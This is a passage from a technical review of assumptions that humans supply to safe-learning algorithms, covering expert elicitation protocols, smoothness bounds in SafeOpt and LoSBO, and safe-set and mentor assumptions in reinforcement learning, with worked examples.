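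The experts will still disagree after the discussion, so the facilitator asks them to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing their estimates and hearing their arguments, rather than on what they themselves believe. O'Hagan reports that groups in his experience have always managed to do this. He also argues that it gives the result a clear meaning, because a SHELF distribution is at least the belief of an imagined person, while a mathematical average of several people's distributions is nobody's belief. This matters for the doubt q about an assumption, since q is a degree of belief and has to belong to someone.

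Groups that seek consensus tend to become overconfident. Suppose two anglers put the 95% quantile for the steepest drop at 10 cm per metre and a third puts it at 16. Averaging their distributions keeps the third angler's higher estimate in the tail. Discussion might remove it, which would be right if the third angler had misread the question but dangerous if they had merely given way to the others. SHELF facilitators are supposed to watch for a group distribution narrower than the first estimates and the discussion justify.

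Delphi, an older family of methods, avoids these pressures by keeping experts apart. They answer by post or online, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. This prevents anyone from dominating, but it also prevents the experts from cross-examining each other. Traditional versions continue until the answers converge, and researchers have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. The European Food Safety Authority's version stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the experts' distributions. The agency's first attempt failed because experts had not read or had not understood the emailed instructions.

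### Choosing a protocol

In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) compared these methods for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. One of the methods was a protocol that the UK's Medical Research Council (MRC) had sponsored for health decisions.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | Source of the final distribution |
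|---|---|---|
| Classical Model | None required | Average weighted by performance on seed questions |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average of the second estimates, usually with equal weights |
| SHELF | Discussion after one private round | Agreement on what an impartial observer would believe |
| Delphi (food safety version) | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Average of the last estimates |
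| MRC | None in the standard version | Average with equal weights |

They found little or no evidence that any of these choices produces better judgements, so their advice is mostly practical. They suggest the MRC protocol when time is short, and SHELF or a consensus version of the MRC protocol when little is known and experts can learn from one another. They advise against consensus methods when deciding whether to pay for more research, because those methods can hide disagreement. Their comparison is not always reliable on details. The same table lists recording experts' reasons as a strength of IDEA and not recording them as a weakness.

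Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare the protocols properly. The only test of SHELF's accuracy they could cite involved three experts. A proper comparison would need many real experts, assigned at random to different protocols, and questions in their own field whose answers later become known.

### Rarely used, even where recommended

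The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which appraises new treatments, has recommended structured protocols for expert elicitation since 2022. In *Are We SEEing It Yet?*, Greaves, Goldbacher and colleagues looked for these protocols in submissions from 2022 to 2025 and found 15 cases that mentioned expert elicitation. Five used a structured protocol, and five used unstructured methods such as interviews. The other five did not elicit anything, although the outside reviewers thought they should have. The search for unstructured methods covered only highly specialised treatments, so it probably missed some.

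Reporting was also poor before the recommendation. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE from 2018 and 2019, of which 23 relied on experts in some form. The experts' views informed 173 inputs, but only four submissions gave specific details of how the companies had obtained those views.

Clinical trials for rare diseases show the same pattern. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) lists five trials that used experts' beliefs as a prior. Four used no existing method, and the fifth borrowed its method from one of those four. The time required may be part of the reason, since Jiang and colleagues allow two weeks to four months to prepare an IDEA elicitation and two to six weeks to carry it out.

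### What an auditor needs to see

Someone who wants to check an elicited number needs a record of how the experts arrived at it. SHELF provides templates that the facilitator fills in during the meeting, and the same items would serve for any protocol:

- The exact wording of each question, with any changes. In the Skua workshops, one question turned out to have two equally valid readings, so the facilitators split it in two.
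- The evidence file, so that an auditor can see what the experts knew and what they missed.
- Each expert's own answers, before the analyst converts or averages them. For four-step questions this includes the stated confidence, without which nobody can check the conversion to 90% intervals.
- The experts' reasons. A second facilitator at the Skua workshops wrote down the discussion, and the notes identified more than 207 factors that could raise or lower losses.
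- First and second estimates side by side, which show whether the group moved towards new evidence or merely towards its loudest member.
- Conflicts of interest, along with the experts' fields and training. Jiang and colleagues would also record why people declined to take part, in case their reasons were related to their opinions.

SHELF names the participants in one document and records their judgements anonymously in another, so readers cannot tell which expert gave which judgement. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering the plan publicly before the elicitation starts, to guard against changes made after the results are in.

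Even careful records have gaps. In 2014 O'Hagan led a SHELF workshop for the UK Department of Health on how common long-term illness would be among people over 85 in 2035. The five experts agreed on a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of them had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan says that he questioned the figure and that the experts had reasons for it, but the record includes neither his challenge nor their reasons. A reader who had only the record would be right to suspect groupthink. The Skua records are classified, so outsiders cannot audit them.

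### Asking about things people can observe

An auditor can check an answer against the world only if the question is about something observable. Hanea and colleagues therefore restrict structured elicitation to quantities that somebody could in principle measure. They warn against invented scales, such as a score for pilot fatigue, because two experts can give the same score and mean different things by it. Experts are also more familiar with observable quantities. The Skua experts had experience of aircraft and crews but not of the multipliers in the department's model, so the analysts asked about numbers of aircraft lost.

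Jiang and colleagues recommend the same for medical trials. A statistician may need a prior for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of recovery with and without a treatment, but few doctors think in odds ratios. The statistician can instead ask how many of 20 patients would recover under each treatment. If a doctor says 8 with standard care and 12 with the new drug, the odds are 8/12 and 12/8, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

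The conversion introduces new problems. The doctor probably anchors the second answer on the first, so the statistician cannot treat the two as independent. Small groups also vary by chance. Even a doctor who knew that 40% of all patients recover should expect 5 to 11 recoveries among 20 patients about nine times in ten. The statistician has to specify whether the question is about the next 20 patients or the average over many groups of 20, and may otherwise mistake chance variation for doubt about the drug.

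Sometimes the analyst can split a hard question into easier ones. O'Hagan's client wanted to know the number of long-term conditions among people over 85 in 2035. That number is the present rate of illness multiplied by the change in the rate and by the future population. Good data existed for the present rate and the population, so the experts had to judge only the change in the rate.

For the lake, it would be better to ask an angler "If surveyors measured the depth at every pair of points one metre apart, what would be the largest difference?" than "What is the Lipschitz constant of the lakebed?" The angler can picture the measurements, and surveyors could check the answer. But the theorem assumes a bound that applies at every distance, not only at one metre. A ledge that drops 9 cm within a hand's width would break a bound of 10 cm per metre, even if the angler's answer of 10 cm were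 correct. The analyst would also have to ask about sudden drops or find a theorem that allows for them.

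## Smoothness bounds in safe Bayesian optimization

When an algorithm tunes a machine by trial and error, engineers need a bound on how sharply performance can change between nearby settings to judge which untested settings are safe. Similarly, a wader who knows the depth at one spot needs to know how steeply the lakebed can drop to judge how far it is safe to go. A small drone's controller, for example, has a few adjustable numbers whose best values depend on details of the motors and frame that nobody has modelled. Someone has to find those values by flying the drone with different settings, some of which would crash it. Doctors face the same problem with a patient when they adjust a deep brain stimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses into the brain.

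Bayesian optimization finds good settings in few trials. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings and uses the model to choose the next trial. The ordinary version may try dangerous settings. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, a version with a proof that it will, with high probability, never try a dangerous setting. The proof requires people to state in advance how smoothly performance varies with the settings. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced part of the method with a rule of thumb, so the proof no longer applied to those implementations.

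### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt treats performance as an unknown function f of the setting x. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h, and each trial returns a noisy reading y of f(x). For the brain stimulator, x could be the pulse strength, f(x) the patient's comfort at that strength, and h the lowest acceptable comfort.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings follow a joint normal distribution. It is defined mainly by its kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at two settings and so expresses numerically how similar the settings are. With the common squared exponential kernel, the correlation falls along a bell curve as the settings move apart, and the length scale determines how quickly.

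From the readings so far, the model calculates a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The standard deviation is small near settings already tried and larger elsewhere. SafeOpt then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts from settings that people have declared safe.
2. It draws a band μ(x) ± βσ(x) around the estimate. The lower edge of the band, ℓ(x), serves as a pessimistic value for f(x).
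3. It adds to the safe set every setting x′ for which some safe setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the two settings and L is a Lipschitz bound on f.
4. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that could be the best and settings whose trial could enlarge the set. It tries whichever of these has the widest band, updates the model and returns to step 2.

A variant popular in robotics does not use L and counts a setting as safe if the lower edge of the band at that setting is above h.

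Both versions are safe only while the band contains f. The theorem gives a value of β for which, with probability at least 1−δ, the band contains f at every setting after every trial in the run. The theorem treats f as fixed and unknown, with randomness only in the noise in the readings, so it does not use the Gaussian process as a prior, as is normally done. It therefore needs a separate assumption to rule out functions that plunge between the settings already tried.

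### The norm and its bound B

That assumption is a bound on a norm. Every kernel generates a family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The family contains all sums of kernel-shaped bumps, with any centres and any positive or negative heights, along with the limits of such sums. For a function made of bumps with heights aᵢ centred at xᵢ, the norm is the square root of

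Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1 if the kernel equals 1 at distance zero. The norm is large when a function takes very different values at settings that are highly correlated under the kernel. If two settings have a correlation of 0.9, a function can have the value 1 at both with a norm of 1.03. A function with the value 1 at one setting and −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 4.47, because the two bumps have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so each must have a height of 10. If the correlation were zero, a norm of 1.41 would be enough for these opposite values.

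People must supply a number B that is at least as large as the norm of f. It enters the width of the band directly. One valid choice of β is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where R bounds the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance used in the model, K is the table of kernel values between the settings tried so far, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. The second term allows for noise. After one trial, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it is about 3.7. If B is 10, β is then 13.7.

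The human inputs are the kernel with its length scale, the noise bound R, the initial safe set, B and, in the original version, L. An engineer can estimate the noise by repeating a trial at a setting known to be safe, but B is much harder to determine. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that converts ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. For some kernels, the norm is a kind of energy that increases with rapid wiggles, which helps intuition but does not produce a number. Calculations from finitely many function values generally give only lower limits. In the example above, two exact readings of 1 and −1 would prove that the norm is at least 4.47, but the function could wiggle between them and have a norm of 50.

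B is also meaningful only for a given kernel. A function with norm 10 under one length scale may lie outside the family for a longer one, and then no value of B is large enough. With the squared exponential kernel, no value of B is large enough for a function with a sharp corner either, because every function in that kernel's family is smooth. A drone's performance could have such a corner at the setting where a motor reaches its maximum torque.

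### Testing the rule of thumb

Most users of SafeOpt avoid specifying B by fixing β at 2, 3 or 4. The safety proof needs the band to hold at every setting throughout the run. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of a normal distribution, but that figure applies to only one setting at one time, and only if f is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 artificial functions built from a squared exponential kernel, each with a norm of exactly 10. They first gave the model 100 random readings of a function and checked whether the band with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, it failed to do so in 2,727 of 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures were concentrated in some of the functions.

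They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They compared β = 2 with the valid formula for β, using δ = 0.01 and three values of B. The table's last column gives performance at the end of the run, on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible value.

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
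|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

On the worst function, the shortcut led to unsafe trials in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. A norm bound of 2.5 led to unsafe trials in 1,338 runs, although the algorithm's guarantee allowed at most 1%, or 100. Fiedler and colleagues deliberately reported a function on which SafeOpt did badly. This is a fair test of the theorem, because its 1% limit applies to each function separately, but the averages are a better guide to how often such functions occur in this collection.

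With B = 2.5, a quarter of its true value, the average failure rate is 0.859%, below the promised 1%. An auditor who tested the algorithm on many functions and looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that B was large enough.

A wrong kernel can also make SafeOpt unsafe. In another of their experiments, the kernel's length scale was four times too long, and SafeOpt again made unsafe trials even though B was the true norm.

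### Why a very large B does not help

A small B is dangerous, but raising B makes SafeOpt more likely to never start exploring. This happened in 30% of runs with the correct B of 10 and in 68% with a B of 20.

The formula for β widens the band as B grows. After one reading with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, σ at the setting just tried is about 0.1. The band there extends 0.2 either side of the estimate with β = 2, but 1.4 when β is calculated with B = 10 and 2.4 with B = 20. If the starting setting is only 1 above the threshold, the algorithm cannot declare any neighbouring setting safe with either value of B, and it has to repeat the trial until the band shrinks.

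*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a function of norm 5. SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1, and with B = 25 it was safe but did not find the best setting in the time allowed. In simulated robot tasks, a small B led to frequent failures, such as a crashed lunar lander, while a large B mostly led to overly cautious exploration or an early stop.

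Caution can be a much greater burden in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a whole way of acting. In the method of Vignola and colleagues, B limits the norm of the difference between a simulator and the real robot. The algorithm draws random models of the robot and requires a planned behaviour to be safe in all of them. For the proof to hold, the number of models must grow roughly in proportion to exp(B²/2) for each dimension of the robot's state. With a single dimension, raising B from 1 to 5 multiplies the number by about 160,000. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer models work in practice, but a user who draws fewer is again relying on a rule of thumb instead of the proof.

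It is also hard to know which values of B are large. An engineer who doubles a guessed slope has some idea of how much caution that adds, but few people have a sense of whether 20 is a generous bound on the norm for a drone controller.

### LoSBO, a rule based on slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. After a reading y at one setting, LoSBO declares every setting within distance d safe if

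y − E − L·d ≥ h

where E is the largest possible noise. The proof takes two steps. The true value at the setting just tried is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d on the way to the new setting. If L, E and the initial safe set are correct, an unsafe trial is impossible, so δ is zero. The Gaussian process now only helps to choose among settings that the rule has already declared safe. A poor kernel or a bold β can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one.

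Suppose a reading is y = 1, with E = 0.1, h = 0 and L = 3. LoSBO treats every setting within (1 − 0.1)/3 = 0.3 of the measured one as certain to be safe. If the true L is 6, the reading guarantees safety only within 0.15. The true value at the measured setting could be as low as 0.9 and could fall by 1.8 over a distance of 0.3, so a setting that LoSBO treats as safe could have a value of −0.9, which is below h.

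Overstating L also causes problems, though they are easier to see. If the true L is 3 and the engineer says 6 to be careful, the safe radius around each trial halves. With four settings to tune at once, the safe region shrinks to a sixteenth of its volume.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. It did better than SafeOpt with the correct B because it could explore boldly, with β = 2, inside the region that the slope rule marked as safe. But Fiedler and colleagues had calculated L from the functions and added 10%. Their tests with wrong inputs changed the kernel and its length scale but not L. The experiments therefore show that LoSBO is not too cautious to be useful when L is nearly exact, but they provide no evidence about an L that an engineer has guessed. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO also has no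 proof that it will find the best setting it could safely reach.

The noise bound E also needs care, because normally distributed noise has no largest value. If its standard deviation is 0.1 and the engineer sets E = 0.2, about one reading in 44 exceeds the true value by more than E. Over 20 trials, the chance of at least one such reading is about 37%. In their main comparison, Fiedler and colleagues used noise with a strict limit and set E to twice that limit. They did this to avoid false alarms, since a reading can fall below the threshold at a safe setting.

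The proof of the slope rule also works with any continuous, increasing function of distance in place of L·d, so the rule can accommodate the ledge in the lakebed that a single figure per metre would miss. Anglers could state the largest drop within 10 cm, within a metre and within five metres, and the analyst could use a curve that allows for all three.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm but estimate its size during the run. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel's family that agree with the readings so far, up to noise. It calculates their norms and uses one near the top of the range as B. More readings constrain the random functions further, which tightens the estimate. The algorithm also works with smaller regions around the settings already tried, where the norm may be lower than over the whole domain.

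In a test on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate fell below the true norm in only two cases. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum's controller over 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

The theorem behind the estimate guarantees less than the test result might suggest. In the experiments, Tokmak and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that B was too small and a further 1% chance that the band failed for other reasons. The guaranteed probability of a safe run was therefore 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and even that figure holds only with 99% confidence.

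The theorem also assumes that the norm of the real function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on f. A person now has to supply the recipe for the random functions, including how many bumps they have and how high the bumps can be. The 200 test functions came from a similar recipe, so the two failures in 200 are weak evidence of how the method would perform on functions that come from motors and joints.

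*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) also estimates the norm from samples. For a function sampled at 50 points, it checks the resulting error bound on a fine grid, which is possible only when the function's values are already available everywhere.

Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from data where every trial must be safe, because the trials needed for the estimate would also have to be safe. The estimate can also be too large. In *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (2026), an algorithm that estimated L from a fitted model progressed slowly at first, probably because it had too little data and overestimated L. With one choice of settings, the overestimate kept the algorithm's safe region from ever reaching the true limit of safety.

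### Allowing some unsafe trials

Another approach allows some unsafe trials. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the user choose a tolerated share α of unsafe trials, which can be small but not zero. Conformal prediction adjusts a model's error bands according to how often they have been wrong. Their algorithm uses feedback from each trial to make these bands more or less cautious, and keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below α whatever the shape of the safety function.

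With this change, the user no longer has to supply B or L, but still has to supply at least one safe setting. If safety readings are noisy, the user also has to supply a limit on how often large errors occur, and the share is guaranteed to stay within α only with probability at least 1−δ.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm an unsafe trial can do. With α = 0.1 and 50 trials, up to five can be unsafe. That may be reasonable for a robot that sometimes falls onto a mat, but it would not be for a patient if a single unsafe trial could cause lasting injury. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a medical version that also sets a permitted rate of violations and returns to standard care when it cannot find an acceptable alternative. In its experiments, this method kept the violation rate below the limit, while ordinary Bayesian optimization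 far exceeded it.

A guarantee can also be weaker because it covers a shorter period. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) presents an algorithm related to SafeOpt, with a theorem about safety in individual iterations, whereas SafeOpt's theorem covers the whole run.

The noise bound in SafeOpt's usual proof excludes frequent extreme errors, which radar and laser sensors can produce. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, instead draw many samples from a model of the noise and use the largest as the bound. For a single safety function, about 500 samples in the first round give more than 99% confidence that the real noise exceeds this bound at most 1% of the time. Later rounds need more samples. Someone must still supply a correct noise model, an initial safe set and the exact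 norm of f, which is the hardest of these to provide.

### Current practice

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that tuned real hardware with Bayesian optimization. Safe versions have tuned drones, industrial drives, pendulums and walking robots. In most practical applications, practitioners still set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3. Stenger and colleagues say that this often invalidates the guarantee but can still produce usefully cautious behaviour. Fiedler and colleagues had similarly concluded that, in practice, SafeOpt and its relatives are cautious methods without a hard guarantee.

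Users of ordinary Bayesian optimization often estimate the kernel's length scale from the data during the run. Many users of safe versions fix it in advance, since a wrong value early on could lead to an unsafe trial. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study that reported safety violations caused by such wrong values. They also note that it is often unclear how to choose the length scale for a truly unknown function. A common choice is a short one, which makes the model generalise less from one setting to another.

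Engineers rarely put other knowledge into the model. Only three of the 110 studies reported a starting estimate μ other than zero or a constant, although a simulator or a similar machine could often provide one.

### Can engineers state a slope?

The case for L is that people can observe what it describes, and that control engineers have long used such bounds to model systems from data. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge in each case whether the resulting bound is reliable.

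L is also a weaker assumption than B. If a function's norm is at most B under a squared exponential kernel, its slope cannot exceed B divided by the length scale. In the experiments above, B was 10 and the length scale about 0.14, so the slope could not exceed about 71. A bound on the slope does not bound the norm, because a function with a gentle slope can have rapid, tiny wiggles that make its norm very large. An analyst can use the slope limit to check a proposed B with an engineer who doesn't know what an RKHS is. If the engineer thinks a slope of 100 is possible, a B of 10 is too small, though ruling out slopes of 71 or more would not show that 10 is large enough.

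Tokmak and colleagues, however, consider L about as hard to estimate as the norm. In one of their examples, a controller multiplies a machine's displacement by a factor a at every step. With a = 0.9999, a displacement of 1 mm shrinks to almost nothing over 100,000 steps. With a = 1.0001, it grows to about 22 metres. Performance can therefore change very little across the settings an engineer has used and then collapse just beyond them. An engineer who judged L from experience would be describing only the range where performance changes slowly, but LoSBO needs a bound that also covers the collapse.

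Simulations can miss steep slopes too. A simulator may be accurate to within 0.05 at every setting and still omit a ripple that repeats every 0.1 and adds about 3 to the slope, enough to turn a true L of 6 into an estimate of 3. An engineer who is confident in the 0.05 error bound can use the simulator's slope and subtract a further 0.1 from every reading. In the earlier example, this would shrink the safe radius from 0.3 to about 0.27, whereas using an L of 6 would shrink it to 0.15. With the subtraction, the engineer vouches for the simulator's error in performance, which is easier to measure than its error in slope.

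To tune several settings at once, LoSBO needs a single distance between combinations of them, so someone must decide how large a change in, say, a motor's gain counts as much as a one-millisecond change in a delay. The value of L depends on that choice.

The readings from a run can sometimes show that L is too small before any harm occurs. Suppose two settings 0.1 apart give readings of 1 and 0.2, and the noise is at most 0.1. The true values then differ by at least 0.6, so the slope between them is at least 6 and an L of 3 is too small. Both settings are safe, and the operator can stop the run and choose a larger L. This check needs no extra readings, but it cannot confirm that L is large enough. It also gives no warning if the first steep stretch the algorithm reaches leads directly to an unsafe setting.

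Stenger and colleagues say that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial and suggest sensitivity analysis or simulation. Two of them, Menn and Trimpe, also helped develop LoSBO, so they are describing a difficulty with their own method. Their discussion of safe methods mentions no study comparing engineers' stated bounds with the true slopes. Without such a study, the preference for L over B rests on the argument that a slope is easier to understand, but people can be overconfident about quantities they understand well.

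The lack of a test matters because LoSBO's safety guarantee depends entirely on L, E and the initial safe set being right. With δ at zero, the risk of an unsafe run is at most q, the probability that at least one of them is wrong. Overconfidence about L therefore raises this limit directly, as it did with the angler's bound.

Seed questions could measure how well engineers estimate slopes. Stenger and colleagues have released TuneControl, a small set of simulated controller-tuning tasks. An analyst could describe each task to engineers, ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the steepest slope, and then calculate that slope on a fine grid. The analyst could also ask the same engineers for the norm bound B, to test whether they estimate slopes better than norms. Simulated tasks would not test their knowledge of worn bearings or loose cables, so the analyst would also want some real machines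 that can be tested at every setting without damage.

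## Starting safe sets and similar situations in reinforcement learning

SafeOpt and LoSBO try one setting, observe the result and start afresh with the next. In reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation in which the algorithm chooses the next. An action can therefore be harmless in itself but lead to a situation where harm can no longer be avoided, as when a tightrope walker has lost balance but not yet fallen. To rule out this delayed danger, designers usually supply knowledge about where the system can safely begin and which situations behave alike.

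### Practising on the low rope

Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), the algorithm of Roderick and colleagues, works in a world with a finite number of states, such as positions on a rope, and a finite number of actions. The designer marks the actions that are dangerous at once by giving them a negative reward. The algorithm does not know how likely each action is to lead to each next state, so it cannot tell at the start which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later. The designer also supplies four other inputs:

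- **The initial safe set Z₀** is a list of state-action pairs, such as "at the third mark on the practice rope, step forward". No listed pair may be dangerous or lead to a state without a listed action. The agent must also be able to travel between any two states in the set without leaving it.
- **The function α** (alpha) matches outcomes. It could match "one mark further along the practice rope" with "one mark further along the real rope".
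- **The distance Δ** (capital delta) limits how much the probabilities of matched outcomes differ.
- **The number τ** (tau) is a lower limit on the probability of anything that can happen at all.

If T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the designer asserts that

Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

where s̃ and ã are the state and action for comparison, and the sum runs over all next states s′. A Δ of 0 means that the two actions behave identically, and the largest possible value is 2. A designer who believes that height makes no difference to the walker's movements would declare Δ = 0 for the same step at the same mark on both ropes.

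ASE carries knowledge from one rope to the other as follows:

1. The agent practises inside the safe set. The algorithm counts the outcomes and calculates an error margin for the estimated probabilities.
2. It adds Δ to this margin to get a margin for the matching step on the real rope.
3. When the total is below τ/2, it treats the outcomes seen in practice as the complete list of what can happen on the real rope. An outcome missing from the list would have a probability of at least τ, which is too large to fit within the margin.
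4. It adds steps on the real rope to the safe set if none of their outcomes leads outside the enlarged set and the agent has a way back.

Under the fourth rule, if the walker falls even once from some mark in practice, ASE will not allow the matching step on the real rope.

The theorem guarantees that the agent stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1−δ. It also bounds the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy by a polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and 1/τ.

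Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two simulated worlds, and it never reached a dangerous state. Three ordinary algorithms reached between 85 and 5,016 dangerous states on average in a grid world with slippery squares, and between 83 and 768 in a platform game. They had built both worlds themselves, so they could supply a correct Δ. In the platform game, jumps from concrete always have full power, while half of those from ice are weak, so the true distance between the two is 1. If they had declared it to be 0, the algorithm could have approved a jump from ice that falls short half the time. They reported no tests with a wrong Δ.

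### A wind that practice cannot reveal

Suppose the designer declares Δ = 0, but wind on the high rope adds a 0.001 chance of falling at each step. The practice rope is sheltered, so practicing on it can't reveal the difference. The probability of falling during a 1,000-step walk is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63, whereas the theorem's bound for the whole run, with the declared Δ and δ = 0.01, was 0.01.

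The correct Δ is 0.002, because the wind lowers the probability of staying on the rope by 0.001 and raises the probability of falling by 0.001. The correct τ is at most 0.001, because a fall now has that probability. With these values, the error margin is always at least 0.002, while the limit τ/2 is at most 0.0005, so ASE would never approve the step and the walker would stay on the practice rope.

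Correcting Δ alone would not prevent the fall. If the designer declares Δ = 0.002 but leaves τ at 0.1, the limit is 0.05, well above the extra 0.002, so ASE infers from practice without falls that a fall on the high rope is impossible. Designers have a practical reason to choose a large τ, since a smaller one requires more practice. In a world with 40 states and three actions, with δ = 0.01, the margin formula requires about 39,000 practice attempts at a single step if τ is 0.1 and about 460 million if τ is 0.001.

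An error in α can be just as dangerous. If α matches "landed on the mat under the practice rope" with "standing on the platform beside the real rope", the algorithm will treat falls from the practice rope as evidence of a harmless outcome on the real one.

ASE keeps recording what happens on the real rope, but it can only add steps to its safe set, not remove them. An operator could do better by stopping the run if the walker wobbled in a way never seen during practice. If the wind causes a fall without such a wobble first, the fall is the first evidence against Δ = 0.

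### One rotten plank

ASE never checks the initial safe set, Z₀. It considers only models in which actions from Z₀ cannot lead out of Z₀, regardless of the data. Suppose the set includes stepping on a rotten plank beside the practice rope, and the plank gives way on 5% of steps. The agent could be hurt on its first step, before the algorithm has learned anything. Over 100 practice steps on the plank, the chance that it gives way at least once is 99.4%.

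The agent may never step on the plank, because ASE mainly practises actions that help establish a route to its goal. A version that explored the whole safe set would be much more likely to step on it. But the error can also spread beyond the original set. ASE approves a new step if each of its outcomes leads to a state with an approved action, so it can approve a route back that ends at the rotten plank.

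Small doubts about the members of a safe set add up, as they do in any list of assumptions. If a set has 200 members and the designer is 99.9% sure that each one is safe, with independent errors, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 18%.

### Asking a mentor

Designers can avoid listing so much in advance if the agent can ask for help. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that leaving it to explore alone is dangerous. They studied agents that explore enough to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent eventually either destroys itself or loses any recognisable opportunity to do so. For a capable agent, losing that opportunity would mean losing most of its abilities. Their alternative, Mentee, leaves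 exploration to a mentor.

The agent of Plaut and colleagues asks when a situation is unfamiliar. It describes each state by n numbers, such as the size and density of a spot on an X-ray, and proceeds in four steps:

1. A learned rule proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar. Among those where the mentor chose the proposed action, it finds the nearest to the present state.
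3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, and uses those answers to improve the rule.

This relies on the assumption of local generalization, which Plaut and colleagues write as follows:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. The left side compares two actions in the present state s, the mentor's action for s and the action the mentor chose in the earlier state s′. If the two actions are the same, the left side is zero, so the assumption matters only where the mentor would act differently in the two states. L acts as a Lipschitz bound. The agent does not need to know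 L, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to it.

The theorem bounds regret, which is how much more total reward the mentor can expect than the agent from the same starting state. Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Since the exponent is below 1, the regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question both approach zero as T grows.

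How quickly they do so depends heavily on n. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, which gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or 3%. For n = 10 it is 21/22, which gives about 534,000 questions, or 53%, and reducing that share to 3% would take 10³³ steps. These are upper limits and the agent may ask less often, but Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of existing data, so that the mentor does not have to cover every kind of situation.

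The limit on the agent's total chance of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's own, has the same weakness. It shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) as the planned number of steps, T, grows. For a million steps, again ignoring constants, this is about 0.03 when n = 1 but 0.53 when n = 10, so the guarantee is very weak in the second case. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) had studied only how to avoid catastrophe, and the later theorem also covers earning reward.

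### The 3 mm spot

Plaut and colleagues illustrate local generalization with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on X-rays, which probably have a similar risk of cancer if their density and location are similar. If the risk jumps just above 3 mm, a naive encoding that treats size as one ordinary coordinate can break the local generalization assumption.

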